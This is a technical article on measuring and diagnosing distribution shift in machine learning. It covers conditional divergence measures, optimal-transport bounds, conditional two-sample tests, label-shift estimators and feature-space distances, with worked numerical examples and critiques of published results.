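The CJSD equals H(Z|X) − H(Z|X,Y), where H is the remaining uncertainty about Z. A classifier's log-loss is the average of −ln of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and the best possible classifier has a log-loss equal to the remaining uncertainty. So the analyst trains one domain classifier on x and another on (x,y), and measures both log-losses on held-out examples. The first loss minus the second estimates the CJSD, and ln 2 minus the first loss estimates the covariate term.

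The table applies this to the three shifts in the symptom and illness example, assuming the best possible classifiers.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss given X | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.693 |
| Log-loss given X and Y | 0.646 | 0.591 | 0.687 |
| Covariate term | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| CJSD | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.006 |

In the first column, people with the same exposure have the same risk in both domains, so learning that someone is ill gives no further information about which domain they come from. This holds however much the inputs differ, so the CJSD is exactly zero under any pure covariate shift. The epidemic, a pure label shift, changes both terms.

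*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) proves that the CJSD limits how well any single model can predict across the domains. In the epidemic example, one model used for both months without the month as an input must have a log-loss at least 0.055 nats higher than the best pair of separate models.

### The share of changed labels

Suppose two teams label photographs from the same source, and their labelling rules differ on 10% of them. On the other 90%, the label does not help to identify the team. On the 10%, the photograph alone leaves an uncertainty of ln 2 about which team labelled it, and the label removes all of that uncertainty. The CJSD is therefore 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.069, and dividing by ln 2 gives back the 10% of photographs that the teams label differently.

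This works only if the inputs match and each rule gives every input one fixed label. In the conditional-shift column above, the new diagnostic rule changed the labels of 4.5% of people, which would give 0.031 if the symptom fully determined the label under each rule. The actual value is 0.006 because the symptom left the diagnosis uncertain under both rules. A single diagnosis is therefore weak evidence of which rule produced it.

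Oda tested the method on Covertype, a dataset of forest types, by swapping the labels of two easily confused classes in a region containing 22% of the examples. Measures that use only the inputs stayed at zero, while the CJSD was nine standard errors above zero. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with labels from many people, the method detected random corruption of 10% of the labels. It found no difference between real groups of annotators, such as fast and slow ones, though it could have missed a small one. Oda also warns against putting the same images in both domains, because a classifier can memorise an image's copy in the other domain.

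### Why zero can be inconclusive

The total information about Z cannot exceed ln 2, so the chain rule puts a ceiling on the CJSD:

CJSD ≤ ln 2 − I(Z;X)

Suppose 99% of the training images are photographs and 1% are sketches, and the test domain has the reverse proportions. The covariate term is then 0.637, so the CJSD can be at most 0.056. It would reach only that value even if the test domain swapped "cat" and "dog" on every image, the same as for changing 8% of the labels when the inputs match. If the domains share no images, the CJSD is zero whether or not the labelling rule changed.

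The ceiling falls because the CJSD weights each input by the uncertainty about its domain. In the earlier example with photographs, paintings and sketches, paintings are equally common in both domains and have a weight of 0.693, while sketches are six times as common in the test domain and have a weight of 0.410. For fixed labels, dividing the CJSD by its ceiling gives the share of changed labels over a shared distribution. Here that distribution is (0.29, 0.42, 0.29), close to the (0.27, 0.47, 0.27) that DISDE uses. The ratio is easier to compare between datasets than the CJSD, but when the ceiling is near zero, small estimation errors can change it greatly.

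Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, uses the two terms to monitor data streams. The monitor reports a conditional shift when the CJSD is clearly above a threshold, and a covariate shift when only the covariate term is. If the covariate term exceeds 0.624 (90% of ln 2) and there is no clear conditional signal, it reports the data as "incomparable". The photographs and sketches above would usually be reported this way. The 90% cutoff is a design choice. Changing it to 80% or 95% did not affect any decision in Oda's benchmark, but no domains in the benchmark were distinct enough to come near the cutoff.

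### How a poor classifier distorts the estimate

Real classifiers don't reach the lowest possible loss. Let ε₁ be the excess loss of the classifier given x, and ε₂ that of the classifier given (x,y). With enough held-out data, the measured difference in loss is CJSD + ε₁ − ε₂. A poor first classifier can therefore make the conditional shift look larger than it is by at most ε₁, and a poor second classifier can make it look smaller by at most ε₂.

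Oda constructed a case of the first error. The inputs in the two domains differed only in their spread, which a linear classifier could not detect from the inputs alone, but the labels carried information about it. The true CJSD was zero, but the estimate was 0.024. Gradient boosting, a more flexible classifier, gave −0.003. In the main experiments, errors consistently shrank the estimates towards zero, so a small value may understate the shift.

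On real data ε₁ and ε₂ are unknown, so these limits do not give a margin of error. The error can be largest under the jagged labelling rule behind Shah and Peters's impossibility result, where the label always matches the domain. Since x determines both, the true CJSD is zero. But a classifier that cannot learn the jagged boundary from x does no better than chance, while one that also sees the label predicts the domain perfectly. The estimate is then ln 2, the largest possible value.

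### The comparison of ten measures

Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets. Some pairs were synthetic, and others came from Covertype and Electricity, a dataset about electricity prices. Oda created covariate shifts by sampling the inputs unevenly and conditional shifts by relabelling examples in part of the input space. The table gives the probability that each measure scores a random conditional-shift pair higher than a random covariate-shift pair.

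| Measure | Probability |
|---|---|
| Two distances between input distributions | 0.00 |
| Five scores based on models' predictions, most of them using swapped predictors | 0.78–0.82 |
| A classifier test that permutes labels among neighbouring inputs | 0.90 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate of I(Z;Y\|X) | 1.00 |
| CJSD | 1.00 |

The input distances score 0.00 because they respond to covariate shifts and cannot detect relabelling, so they rank every covariate pair higher. The test design helps explain the perfect scores of the last two measures. They estimate a quantity that is zero for one group of pairs by definition and positive for the other, and Oda built the pairs so that the groups were distinct. The comparison shows that the estimators work on such data, which had at most 54 input variables, but not how they handle subtle shifts that nobody designed.

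The two leading estimators performed differently in a second experiment. Oda changed 30% of the labels in a task with two informative variables, then added irrelevant variables, up to 512, with 6,000 examples per domain. The nearest-neighbour estimate was perfect up to 32 variables, fell to 0.72 at 64, and was no better than chance from 256. In high dimensions most points are about equally far apart, so an input's nearest neighbours are no longer similar to it. The permutation test, which also needs neighbours, had already failed at 16 variables.

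The CJSD with random forests scored 1.00 up to 128 variables. At 256 variables the forests failed, but gradient boosting scored 1.00. With 12,000 examples per domain, gradient boosting also scored 1.00 at 512 variables. More data did not fix the nearest-neighbour estimate at any size Oda tried. This setting suits classifiers built from decision trees, which can ignore irrelevant variables. Image networks spread information over many features, so the same sample sizes may not be enough for image data.

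### Pairing inputs by optimal transport

DataShifts starts from a plan that assigns the probability at each training input to test inputs, like a schedule for moving sand from piles into holes. Chen and Xia choose the plan γ that minimises

E_γ[distance between x and x′] + β H(γ | independent pairing)

Here x is a training input, x′ is a test input, and H(γ | independent pairing) is the relative entropy, which measures how far the plan departs from pairing inputs at random. The minimum is the covariate term, S_cov, and the plan that achieves it is γ*. The conditional term is the average difference between the two label distributions over these pairs:

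S_cpt = E_γ*[ W₁( P(Y|X=x), Q(Y|X=x′) ) ]

W₁ is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one label distribution into the other. For labels 0 and 1, it is the difference between the two probabilities of label 1. A positive β ensures there is only one best plan, so the conditional term has a single value. The term also never requires a domain's label distribution where that domain has no data, which avoids the problem that made the term in Zhao and colleagues' bound arbitrary. If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains and β is zero, every input pairs with itself. If each domain also assigns every input a fixed label, the term is the average difference between the two labeling rules.

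*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) distinguishes "pair" shift, which compares labels across a pair of inputs, from "point" shift, which compares labels at a single input. The labels in a pair may differ only because the inputs do.

To estimate the term, Chen and Xia average the distances between the observed labels of paired examples. Noisy labels inflate this average. In the ordinary month of the illness example, people with the symptom have a 47% chance of being ill, so two of them will have different diagnoses about half the time, even within the same domain. In a simulation with a true shift of 1, the estimate was too high by 0.14 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 0.49 when it was 1. With almost no noise the error was under 0.01, but this was a lenient test of the pairing because small mismatches in both directions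 cancel around a shift of 1. If the true shift were zero, they would all add to the estimate.

### The error bound

Chen and Xia use the two terms to bound a model's test error:

test error ≤ training error + L_h L′ S_cov + L S_cpt

The three constants are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a quantity can change. L_h is the most that the model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. L′ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the output, and L is the same limit for changes in the label. For absolute error, L′ and L are both 1. For logistic regression, L_h is the length of the weight vector divided by 4.

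The proof starts with one training example and the test example paired with it. The model's outputs on the two differ by at most L_h times the distance between the inputs, which changes the loss by at most L′ times that difference. The difference in labels adds at most L times the distance between them. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound, which applies to both regression and classification, and to noisy labels. L_h is hard to compute for large networks, so Chen and Xia treat the network's features as the inputs and need the constant only for the final layer.

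### A conditional shift where no rule changed

Suppose the label is always half the input, y = x/2. The training inputs are 0 and 1, and the test inputs are 2 and 3, each equally common within its domain. Every way of pairing training inputs with test inputs gives an average distance of 2, so the entropy term determines the pairing, and DataShifts pairs them at random. The training labels are 0 and 0.5 and the test labels are 1 and 1.5, so the paired labels differ by 1 on average. DataShifts therefore reports a conditional term of 1, even though the same smooth rule produced all the labels.

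Suppose instead that the test labels follow y = x/2 − 1, so they are 0 and 0.5, the same as in training. The table compares the two cases, using absolute error as the loss, for a model that has learned y = x/2 and so has no training error.

| | Test labels x/2 | Test labels x/2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DataShifts covariate term | 2 | 2 |
| DataShifts conditional term | 1 | 0.25 |
| CJSD | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling on the CJSD | 0 | 0 |
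| Model's test error | 0 | 1 |
| Bound on test error | 2 | 1.25 |

The conditional term falls from 1 in the first test domain to 0.25 in the second, even though the model is perfect on the first and badly wrong on the second. Both bounds hold, but they rank the two domains in the wrong order. In the first domain, the model's output and the correct label rise together, so the error stays at zero, but the bound adds the two changes as if they could only increase the error.

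The CJSD is zero in both cases, and its ceiling shows that the data are insufficient to determine whether the labelling rule changed. This is the better result for someone who wants to know about the rule. The DataShifts term measures how much the labels differ between the closest inputs available, which is useful even without common support. To interpret it as a change of rule, an analyst has to assume that labels barely vary over the distances between paired inputs, so those distances should be reported with the score.

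### Enzymes, coloured digits and PACS

Chen and Xia first applied DataShifts to data from a public competition to predict the temperature stability of mutated enzymes. The data had 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families, and each family was a domain with its own relation between 20 input features and stability. They trained a small network on the 60 families with the lowest error in a preliminary run and tested it on each of the other 120. The estimated bounds were mostly slightly above the actual errors and rose with them. The conditional term was large, and Chen and Xia conclude that conditional shift made the competition so hard. This may be correct, but noisy measurements and differences between the training and test inputs also raise the term, and the bound would follow the test error whichever of these was the cause.

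They then estimated the bound repeatedly during training on ColoredMNIST, in which a digit's colour predicts its label differently in each domain. The bound followed the test error closely. CORAL and MMD, two methods that make features similar across domains, had lower bounds and lower errors than plain training. On PACS, the bound was looser and followed only the error's trend.

In one ColoredMNIST test domain, the relation between colour and label is the reverse of that in training. The conditional term there varied little with β, staying between 1.45 and 1.49 for values of β from 0.001 to 0.2. If two different labels count as 2 apart, about 73% of the compared labels disagreed, roughly as expected if digits were paired by colour. The same images would give a lower value with a network that relied on the digits' shapes, because shape has the same relation to the label in every domain. The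 conditional term computed from learned features therefore depends on the network as well as the dataset.

### Conditional two-sample tests

Statisticians approach the same problem with conditional two-sample tests, which give a p-value for the hypothesis that P(Y|X) is the same in two domains. Where both domains have data, this hypothesis is true exactly when the CJSD is zero. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) notes that the question is trivial outside this shared region. When the domains barely overlap, a large p-value is therefore as inconclusive as a CJSD of zero.

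*Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) explains that an ordinary two-sample test on the pairs (x,y) is unsuitable for detecting conditional shift because it can also reject when only the inputs differ. If the input distributions match, equal conditionals imply equal joint distributions, so one can compare the observed difference with the differences obtained after randomly reassigning examples to domains. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) gives a test of this kind.

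*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) describes two ways to test whether P(Y|X) is the same in both domains when the input distributions differ. The first applies a conditional independence test, such as Shah and Peters's. The second weights each test example by p(x)/q(x), the ratio of the training input density to the test input density. If P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, the weighted test data have the same joint distribution as the training data, and no classifier can tell them apart better than chance. The paper also extends Shah and Peters's impossibility result to samples of fixed size. Its weighted tests avoid this result by assuming an accurate estimate of the density ratio.

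In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, with ten input variables, the average label differed by 0.5 between domains at every input. The table shows how often four tests detected this difference at a sample size of 2,000, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. In the first column, the input distributions are normal and the density ratio has no upper limit. In the second, they cut both distributions off at ±0.5 in every variable, which keeps the ratio within limits.

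| Test | Unlimited density ratio | Limited density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on weighted data | 9% | 99% |
| Kernel test on weighted data | 9% | 100% |
| Shah and Peters's covariance test | 70% | 93% |
| Kernel smoothing over neighbouring inputs | 49% | 100% |

The best domain classifier would be right 84% of the time on the domains in the first column, so they are not extremely different. Yet the two weighted tests almost never detected the shift, because they depend on weights that are hard to estimate and sometimes enormous. Truncating the inputs also makes the labels easier to model, so overlap may not explain the whole improvement. No test was best everywhere. The covariance test, for example, lost power in another simulation with highly variable labels. On superconductor data with 81 input variables, several weighted tests raised too many false alarms when a simple model estimated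 the density ratio. A more flexible model reduced the false alarms.

*Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the number of input variables grows, a common kernel test on the pairs (x,y) gradually becomes a comparison of the labels alone, because all inputs look about equally far apart. The test then misses any conditional shift that leaves the overall label distribution unchanged. In the paper's simulations, it had no useful power with 200 or more input variables. The paper's own test uses a model trained to generate labels for a given input instead of searching for neighbours. It requires two labels for each input, so it suits a designer who has asked two teams to annotate the same images. Oda advises against this arrangement for the CJSD.

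A p-value doesn't measure the size of a shift, since a large enough sample can make a trivial difference significant. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) is more useful to a benchmark designer because it gives a confidence interval for a quantity that corresponds to the average total variation distance between the two conditional distributions. Like the weighted tests, its method relies on density ratios, which *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) warns become unreliable where one domain has many inputs and the other only a few.

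## Detecting, estimating and removing label shift

Measuring a conditional shift requires labels from both domains, but test data are often unlabeled. Under label shift, the inputs of each class have the same distribution in both domains, so an analyst can still estimate how often each label occurs in the test data.

### Estimating label frequencies from predictions

A classifier's confusion matrix records how often it gives each prediction to examples of each true class. A fixed classifier's prediction ŷ depends on the class only through the input, so if P(X|Y) is the same in both domains, P(ŷ|Y) is too. Lipton and colleagues use this to write the frequency of each prediction in the test domain as

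q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

This gives one equation for each possible prediction and one unknown for each class. The analyst estimates p(ŷ|y) on held-out training data, counts the predictions on the test inputs, and solves for the label frequencies q(y). With two classes, the solution is

prevalence = (test-positive rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the symptom example, the classifier that calls people ill whenever they have the symptom has a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. It flags 45% of people in the epidemic, so the estimated prevalence is (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 50%, which is correct. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, because the formula corrects for its usual errors.

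Epidemiologists were correcting screening tests this way in the 1960s. Data-mining researchers already knew the method as "adjusted classify and count" when Lipton and colleagues popularized it as black box shift estimation (BBSE), as Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*.

### Three conditions

The two conditions are that P(X|Y) stays fixed and that every class in the test data also occurs in the training data. Suppose 10% of the people tested have the old illness and another 20% have a new one, absent from the training data, that causes the symptom equally often. The test-positive rate is then 31%, and the formula puts the prevalence of the old illness at 30% instead of 10%.

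The third condition is that the confusion matrix is invertible, which for two classes means the true-positive and false-positive rates differ. The classifier that labels everyone healthy fails this condition, although it is the most accurate one in the ordinary month. Both its rates are zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities instead of hard predictions in such cases. The average predicted probability of illness is 0.381 for ill people, 0.069 for healthy people and 0.225 for everyone in the epidemic. With these numbers, the same formula gives 50% again.

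A confusion matrix that is barely invertible gives very imprecise estimates. With 1,000 test inputs and exactly known error rates, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for the symptom classifier and 28 points for a classifier with rates of 0.30 and 0.25. Lipton and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the classifier whose confusion matrix has the largest minimum singular value, a measure of how far the matrix is from being non-invertible. Calculating it requires only training labels.

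Under the same three conditions, the label frequencies have changed if and only if the prediction frequencies have. An analyst can therefore detect label shift by comparing the classifier's outputs in the two domains, which is much easier than comparing the inputs. Lipton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits after removing half of the fives from the training data. Their test detected the change more often than a kernel test on the images did. But covariate shift can also change the predictions, so a positive result doesn't identify the type of shift.

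### Why unlabelled data can't identify the type of shift

In the example, a test-positive rate of 45% implies a prevalence of 50% under label shift, where P(X|Y) is fixed, but 22.5% under covariate shift, where P(Y|X) is fixed. More unlabelled data would not help an analyst choose between these estimates, because both shifts produce the same test inputs.

An estimator called SLD, after its inventors' initials, starts at one answer and converges to the other. It first averages the predicted probabilities, which gives 22.5%. It then uses this figure as the new prevalence, recalculates each person's probability by Bayes' rule, and averages again. The next estimates are 35%, 42% and 46%, and they converge to 50%. The recalculation is correct only if P(X|Y) is fixed, so an analyst who expects covariate shift should stop at the first average.

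Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out a label shift. In the example, a label shift can only produce test-positive rates between 10% and 80%. A rate of 5% would imply a prevalence of −7%, which is impossible, so the rate must reflect sampling error or a change in P(X|Y). When the inputs are more detailed, Lipton and colleagues suggest a stricter check: reweighting the training examples by the estimated label frequencies and testing whether their inputs then match the test inputs.

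Such a check cannot rule out covariate shift if the training data cover the test inputs, because covariate shift assumes only that P(Y|X) is fixed and allows any distribution of inputs. When the inputs are detailed, passing the check is some evidence for label shift, since few covariate shifts would alter the input distribution in the same way as a change in class frequencies. Passing is no evidence for label shift when the only input is a single yes/no symptom.

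Factorizable joint shift is a broader assumption. It requires only that the weight q(x,y)/p(x,y) be a function of x times a function of y, so it includes both covariate shift and label shift. It therefore allows both answers in the symptom example and doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, extends the theory to labels that are not categories, and notes that nobody can meaningfully predict the test labels or their distribution without an assumption about the shift.

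Estimating accuracy without labels has the same problem. Moreo proves that a perfect method for estimating prevalence, calibrating a classifier on the test domain, or predicting its accuracy there could be used to solve the other two tasks. In the example, the symptom classifier's error rate is 15% under label shift and 25% under covariate shift.

### What labels add

A small labelled sample is enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift in this case. Among 100 randomly chosen test examples, an analyst would expect about 50 ill people under label shift and 22 or 23 under covariate shift, with a standard error of at most 5.

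The analyst can then compare P(X|Y) one class at a time. Under label shift, 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people still have the symptom, compared with 94% and 31% under covariate shift. This works even for continuous inputs, because each class usually has many examples in both domains. Shuffling the domain assignments within each class gives a valid test, and Shah and Peters's impossibility result doesn't apply because the variable held fixed is a label with few values. So with labelled data, the analyst can test for label shift without assuming smoothness, but generally can't do the same for covariate shift. The test may still miss small changes in high-dimensional inputs.

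DISDE, the decomposition by Cai and colleagues, can also be run with the label in place of X. The weights then come from class counts instead of a domain classifier. Under the covariate shift, the symptom classifier's error rises from 11% to 25%. DISDE using the label attributes about +16 points to changes within the classes and −2 points to label frequencies, while DISDE using the symptom attributes the whole rise to the inputs. Running both versions can show which description fits better, unless opposite changes cancel out.

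### Removing label shift from a test set

A benchmark designer who has labels can match the test set's label frequencies to those of the training data. Suppose the epidemic test set has 500 ill and 500 healthy people, and the target is 10% ill. The designer can keep all the healthy people and 56 randomly chosen ill people, or keep everyone and give each ill person a weight of 0.2 and each healthy person a weight of 1.8. The weighted set is about as informative as 610 unweighted examples, while the resampled set has 556. Since this was a pure label shift, either method restores the whole training distribution, and every classifier's error rate returns to its level in the training domain.

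Neither method changes the distribution of inputs within each class. In the covariate-shift example, 94% of ill people and 31% of healthy people still have the symptom after the same correction. The correction also creates a conditional shift. The probability of illness given the symptom was 0.47 in both domains, but it falls to 0.25 in the corrected test set, and the symptom classifier's error rises from 25% to 28%. A designer who wants to isolate a covariate shift should therefore not routinely equalise label frequencies.

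Changes within classes often come from unrecorded subclasses. González and colleagues give the example of ecologists who count broad groups of plankton in photographs of seawater. If only one species in a group multiplies, the group becomes more common and its overall appearance changes. With species labels, this would be an ordinary label shift, and resampling by species would remove it.

### Label frequencies and accuracy in TableShift

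Gardner and colleagues tested 19 types of model on the fifteen TableShift tasks and found a correlation of 0.71 between the change in label frequency and the drop in accuracy. They measured the change as the squared difference between the shares of positive labels in the two domains. The table shows six of the tasks, with the drop in accuracy for a tuned baseline model.

| Task | Positive labels, training domain → test domain | Drop in accuracy (points) |
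|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance | 22.4% → 63.6% | 14.5 |
| Repayment of home equity loans | 25.5% → 56.9% | 22.6 |
| Students' answers | 69.5% → 43.7% | 34.5 |
| Low college completion rate | 12.7% → 31.1% | 11.2 |
| Hypertension | 40.2% → 58.4% | 4.4 |
| Income | 32.1% → 39.8% | 1.3 |

The first four tasks have the largest changes in label frequency and the largest drops. Hypertension is an exception because its label frequency changes almost as much as the college task's, but its drop is much smaller. This is hard to see in the paper's list of shift sizes, which appears to swap the values for hypertension and diabetes.

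Gardner and colleagues also report that accuracy in the training domain and the change in label frequency together explain over 99% of the variance in test accuracy (R² = 0.996). This figure is almost certainly too high. With their published accuracies for CatBoost, the best model overall, the two variables explain about 74% of the variance, compared with 60% for training-domain accuracy alone. They probably measured variation from zero instead of from the mean, because R² reaches 0.99 only when calculated that way.

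Part of the correlation is arithmetic. The accuracy of a rule that never predicts a positive equals the share of negative examples, so it falls by exactly as much as that share does, whatever happens to the inputs. In the task of predicting high blood lead levels in children, 97.1% of training-domain examples and 92.0% of test examples are negative, and all twelve models tested had accuracies equal to those percentages. Most models also matched the accuracy of such a rule on the sepsis and home equity tasks.

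The correlation also doesn't show that the shifts were label shifts in the strict sense. The domains differ in the borrowers' estimated risk in the home equity task, and in body mass index in the hypertension task. Selecting people by characteristics that predict the label changes the label frequencies even if P(Y|X) is fixed. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drops and conditional shift, but their measure of conditional shift, a distance between learned features, doesn't use the test labels.

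Training methods meant to protect against label shift often lowered accuracy in both domains. On the public health insurance task, one of them scored 36.4% on the test set, the same as always predicting no coverage, while the other models scored 59% to 69%. Without test inputs, these methods could not estimate the new label frequencies and could only guard against unfavourable frequencies in general.

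### How prevalence estimators fare under each type of shift

González and colleagues compared six estimators of the share of Amazon book and electronics reviews that are positive. Each estimator used a logistic regression trained on 5,000 reviews and was tested on samples of 500. The table gives the average error in percentage points. In the first column of results, the share of positive reviews differs by about 50 points between training and test data. In the second, the training reviews are all about electronics, the test reviews are all about books, and half of each set is positive. The third is the same except that 75% of the test reviews are positive.

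| Estimator | Method | Label shift | Covariate shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | Counts positive predictions | 16.7 | 10.7 | 23.1 |
| ACC | Corrects the count with the confusion matrix | 8.9 | 14.7 | 22.5 |
| PCC | Averages predicted probabilities | 16.0 | 6.5 | 21.3 |
| PACC | Corrects this average in the same way | 3.6 | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| DyS | Mixes the two classes' scores to match the test scores | 3.0 | 14.2 | 18.8 |
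| SLD | Updates prevalence and probabilities in turn | 2.4 | 20.0 | 23.6 |

SLD is the best estimator under label shift and the worst under covariate shift, while PCC is the best under covariate shift, as theory predicts, but nearly the worst under label shift. Moving entirely from electronics to books is an extreme test, because the words that matter in book reviews may never appear in the electronics reviews used for training. When the mix of products changed by only half and the share of positive reviews again rose from 50% to 75%, the errors of ACC, PACC and SLD were 2 to 4 points, while PCC's was about 11.

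ACC, the estimator equivalent to BBSE, occasionally made large errors, mostly when 2% or 98% of the training reviews were positive. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates was below 0.05.

Another experiment changed only the number of positive reviews in one product category. The estimators that correct for label shift became less accurate, while the uncorrected CC and PCC improved by accident, because the classifier's difficulty with one category offset their usual bias. A conditional shift, created by changing how many stars count as positive, made all six estimators less accurate. González and colleagues conclude that no existing estimator handles every type of shift, and that there is no general way to reliably identify which type is present.

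### When labels and a few inputs shift together

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes an assumption for mixed cases called sparse joint shift. The joint distribution of the label and at most m inputs may change in any way, but the distribution of the other inputs, given the label and the shifted inputs, stays fixed. For example, the share of customers who leave a company may rise in some states and fall in others, while departing customers in each state look the same as before, so each state has an ordinary label shift. Sparse joint shift reduces to label shift if no inputs shift, and it also includes covariate shifts driven by only a few inputs.

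Unlabelled test data are enough to identify the shift if the remaining inputs contain enough information about the label after removing the inputs that shifted and any other set of up to m inputs that might have shifted instead. At every combination of values of the removed inputs, the distributions of the remaining inputs in the different classes must be linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. For two classes, the distributions only have to differ. Some inputs must remain after removing both sets, so fewer than half of the inputs may shift. The symptom example fails this condition because it has only one input. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) generalises the condition and shows that it fails if the possibly shifted inputs contain as much information about the label as the full set of inputs.

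Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, reweights the training examples so that their inputs match the test inputs, using weights that depend only on the label and a few inputs. It then estimates test accuracy from the weighted examples. In the main case study, a model predicts whether people test positive for COVID-19. The positive rate is 40% for both young and old people in the training data, but 50% for the young and 80% for the old in the test data. The model's accuracy fell by 15.5 points. SEES estimated a fall of 16.7 points and correctly identified age as the shifted input. BBSE, which assumes label shift, estimated 26.3 points, and KLIEP, a method for covariate shift, estimated 1.6.

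This simulation satisfied the assumption behind SEES exactly. Chen and colleagues also used census data with real shifts between states or years, where the assumption may not hold. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two versions of SEES and the two older methods.

| Task | SEES, continuous inputs | SEES, discrete inputs | BBSE | KLIEP |
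|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES was clearly better on employment. On insurance, its discrete version was slightly worse than BBSE, although the paper describes SEES as consistently better. SEES also did slightly worse than BBSE when only the labels shifted, and its errors often grew as more inputs shifted.

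*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) treats a related case in which the analyst selects the inputs that may affect the change. The probability of the label given the selected inputs may change, but the distribution of the other inputs, given the label and the selected inputs, stays fixed.

In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) estimate accuracy without searching for shifted inputs. They divide each input and the model's prediction into ten bins, then reweight the training examples as little as possible so that every bin is as common as in the test data. They report 30–70% better estimates of test error than existing methods, in about a tenth of the computing time.

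They also say that the method's key assumption, that one model can do well in both domains, holds under covariate shift and label shift if a common labelling rule exists. With noisy labels, a label shift changes P(Y|X), so there is no common rule. The weights depend only on the inputs and the model's predictions, so the reweighted data keep the training domain's P(Y|X). In the epidemic, the method would therefore estimate the symptom classifier's error at 25%, when the true error is 15%.

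## What distances between feature distributions show and miss

Estimating prevalence or accuracy without test labels requires an assumption about the type of shift. Many benchmark designers make no such assumption and instead report a feature-space distance, which measures how much the inputs differ between two datasets. They compute it without labels, from either the raw inputs or a trained network's features. Treating this distance as a forecast of how far accuracy will fall causes problems, because accuracy also depends on the labels and the model.

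### Four distances

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel k, a function that is large when two inputs are similar. It compares the average similarity within each domain with the average similarity between domains:

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(z,z′)] − 2E[k(x,z)]

Here x and x′ are independent training inputs, and z and z′ are independent test inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, whose value falls smoothly as two inputs move apart, MMD is zero only if the training and test inputs have the same distribution. The kernel's width determines which differences between the distributions affect MMD most. A very wide kernel responds mainly to a difference in averages.

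Chen and Xia compare labels using the Wasserstein distance W₁, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When β is zero, the covariate term in their DataShifts algorithm is W₁ applied to inputs.

The Fréchet distance reduces each domain's features to their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½)

The squared Fréchet distance between two sets of features is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with the same means and covariances as those sets. It does not detect differences between the feature distributions that leave their means and covariances unchanged.

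The last measure is the accuracy of a domain classifier. Ye and colleagues prove that, with equal numbers of examples from each domain, the best possible accuracy is ½∫max(p(x), q(x))dx. This equals one half plus half the total variation distance, so it ranges from 50% for identical domains to 100% for domains with no inputs in common.

The table gives all four distances for the three shifts in the symptom and illness example. The kernel for MMD is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for different ones. The last row gives the error rate of the classifier that predicts illness whenever X=1. Its error rate in the training domain is 11%.

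| | Label shift | Covariate shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Best domain classifier | 64% | 64% | 50% |
| Classifier's error rate | 15% | 25% | 6.5% |

Benchmark designers also use distances to choose test sets. According to *Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), the language benchmark BOSS uses SimCSE, a method that turns sentences into vectors, to measure how similar datasets are in meaning. It then uses these similarities to make the splits between training and test data as challenging as possible. This assumes that text far from the training data will be hard for a model. *Rethinking GA²Ms* measures difficulty directly for its own tabular splits, by searching for regions of the data where a simple model predicts badly.

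### Labels can change while the inputs stay the same

In the last column of the table, the new diagnostic rule changes only labels, and every distance is zero. Each distance is a function of the two input distributions, so a change that leaves both of them the same cannot affect it. Larger samples or a different distance between the inputs would not help. The same is true of sentence embeddings. If annotators of one dataset count "this is sick" as praise and annotators of another count it as a complaint, the sentence has the same vector in both.

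The first two columns show the reverse problem. The inputs change in the same way, so each of the four distances is the same in both columns, but the error rate rises by 4 points in one and 14 in the other. In Oda's comparison of ten measures, the two input distances were likewise larger for every covariate shift than for any conditional shift.

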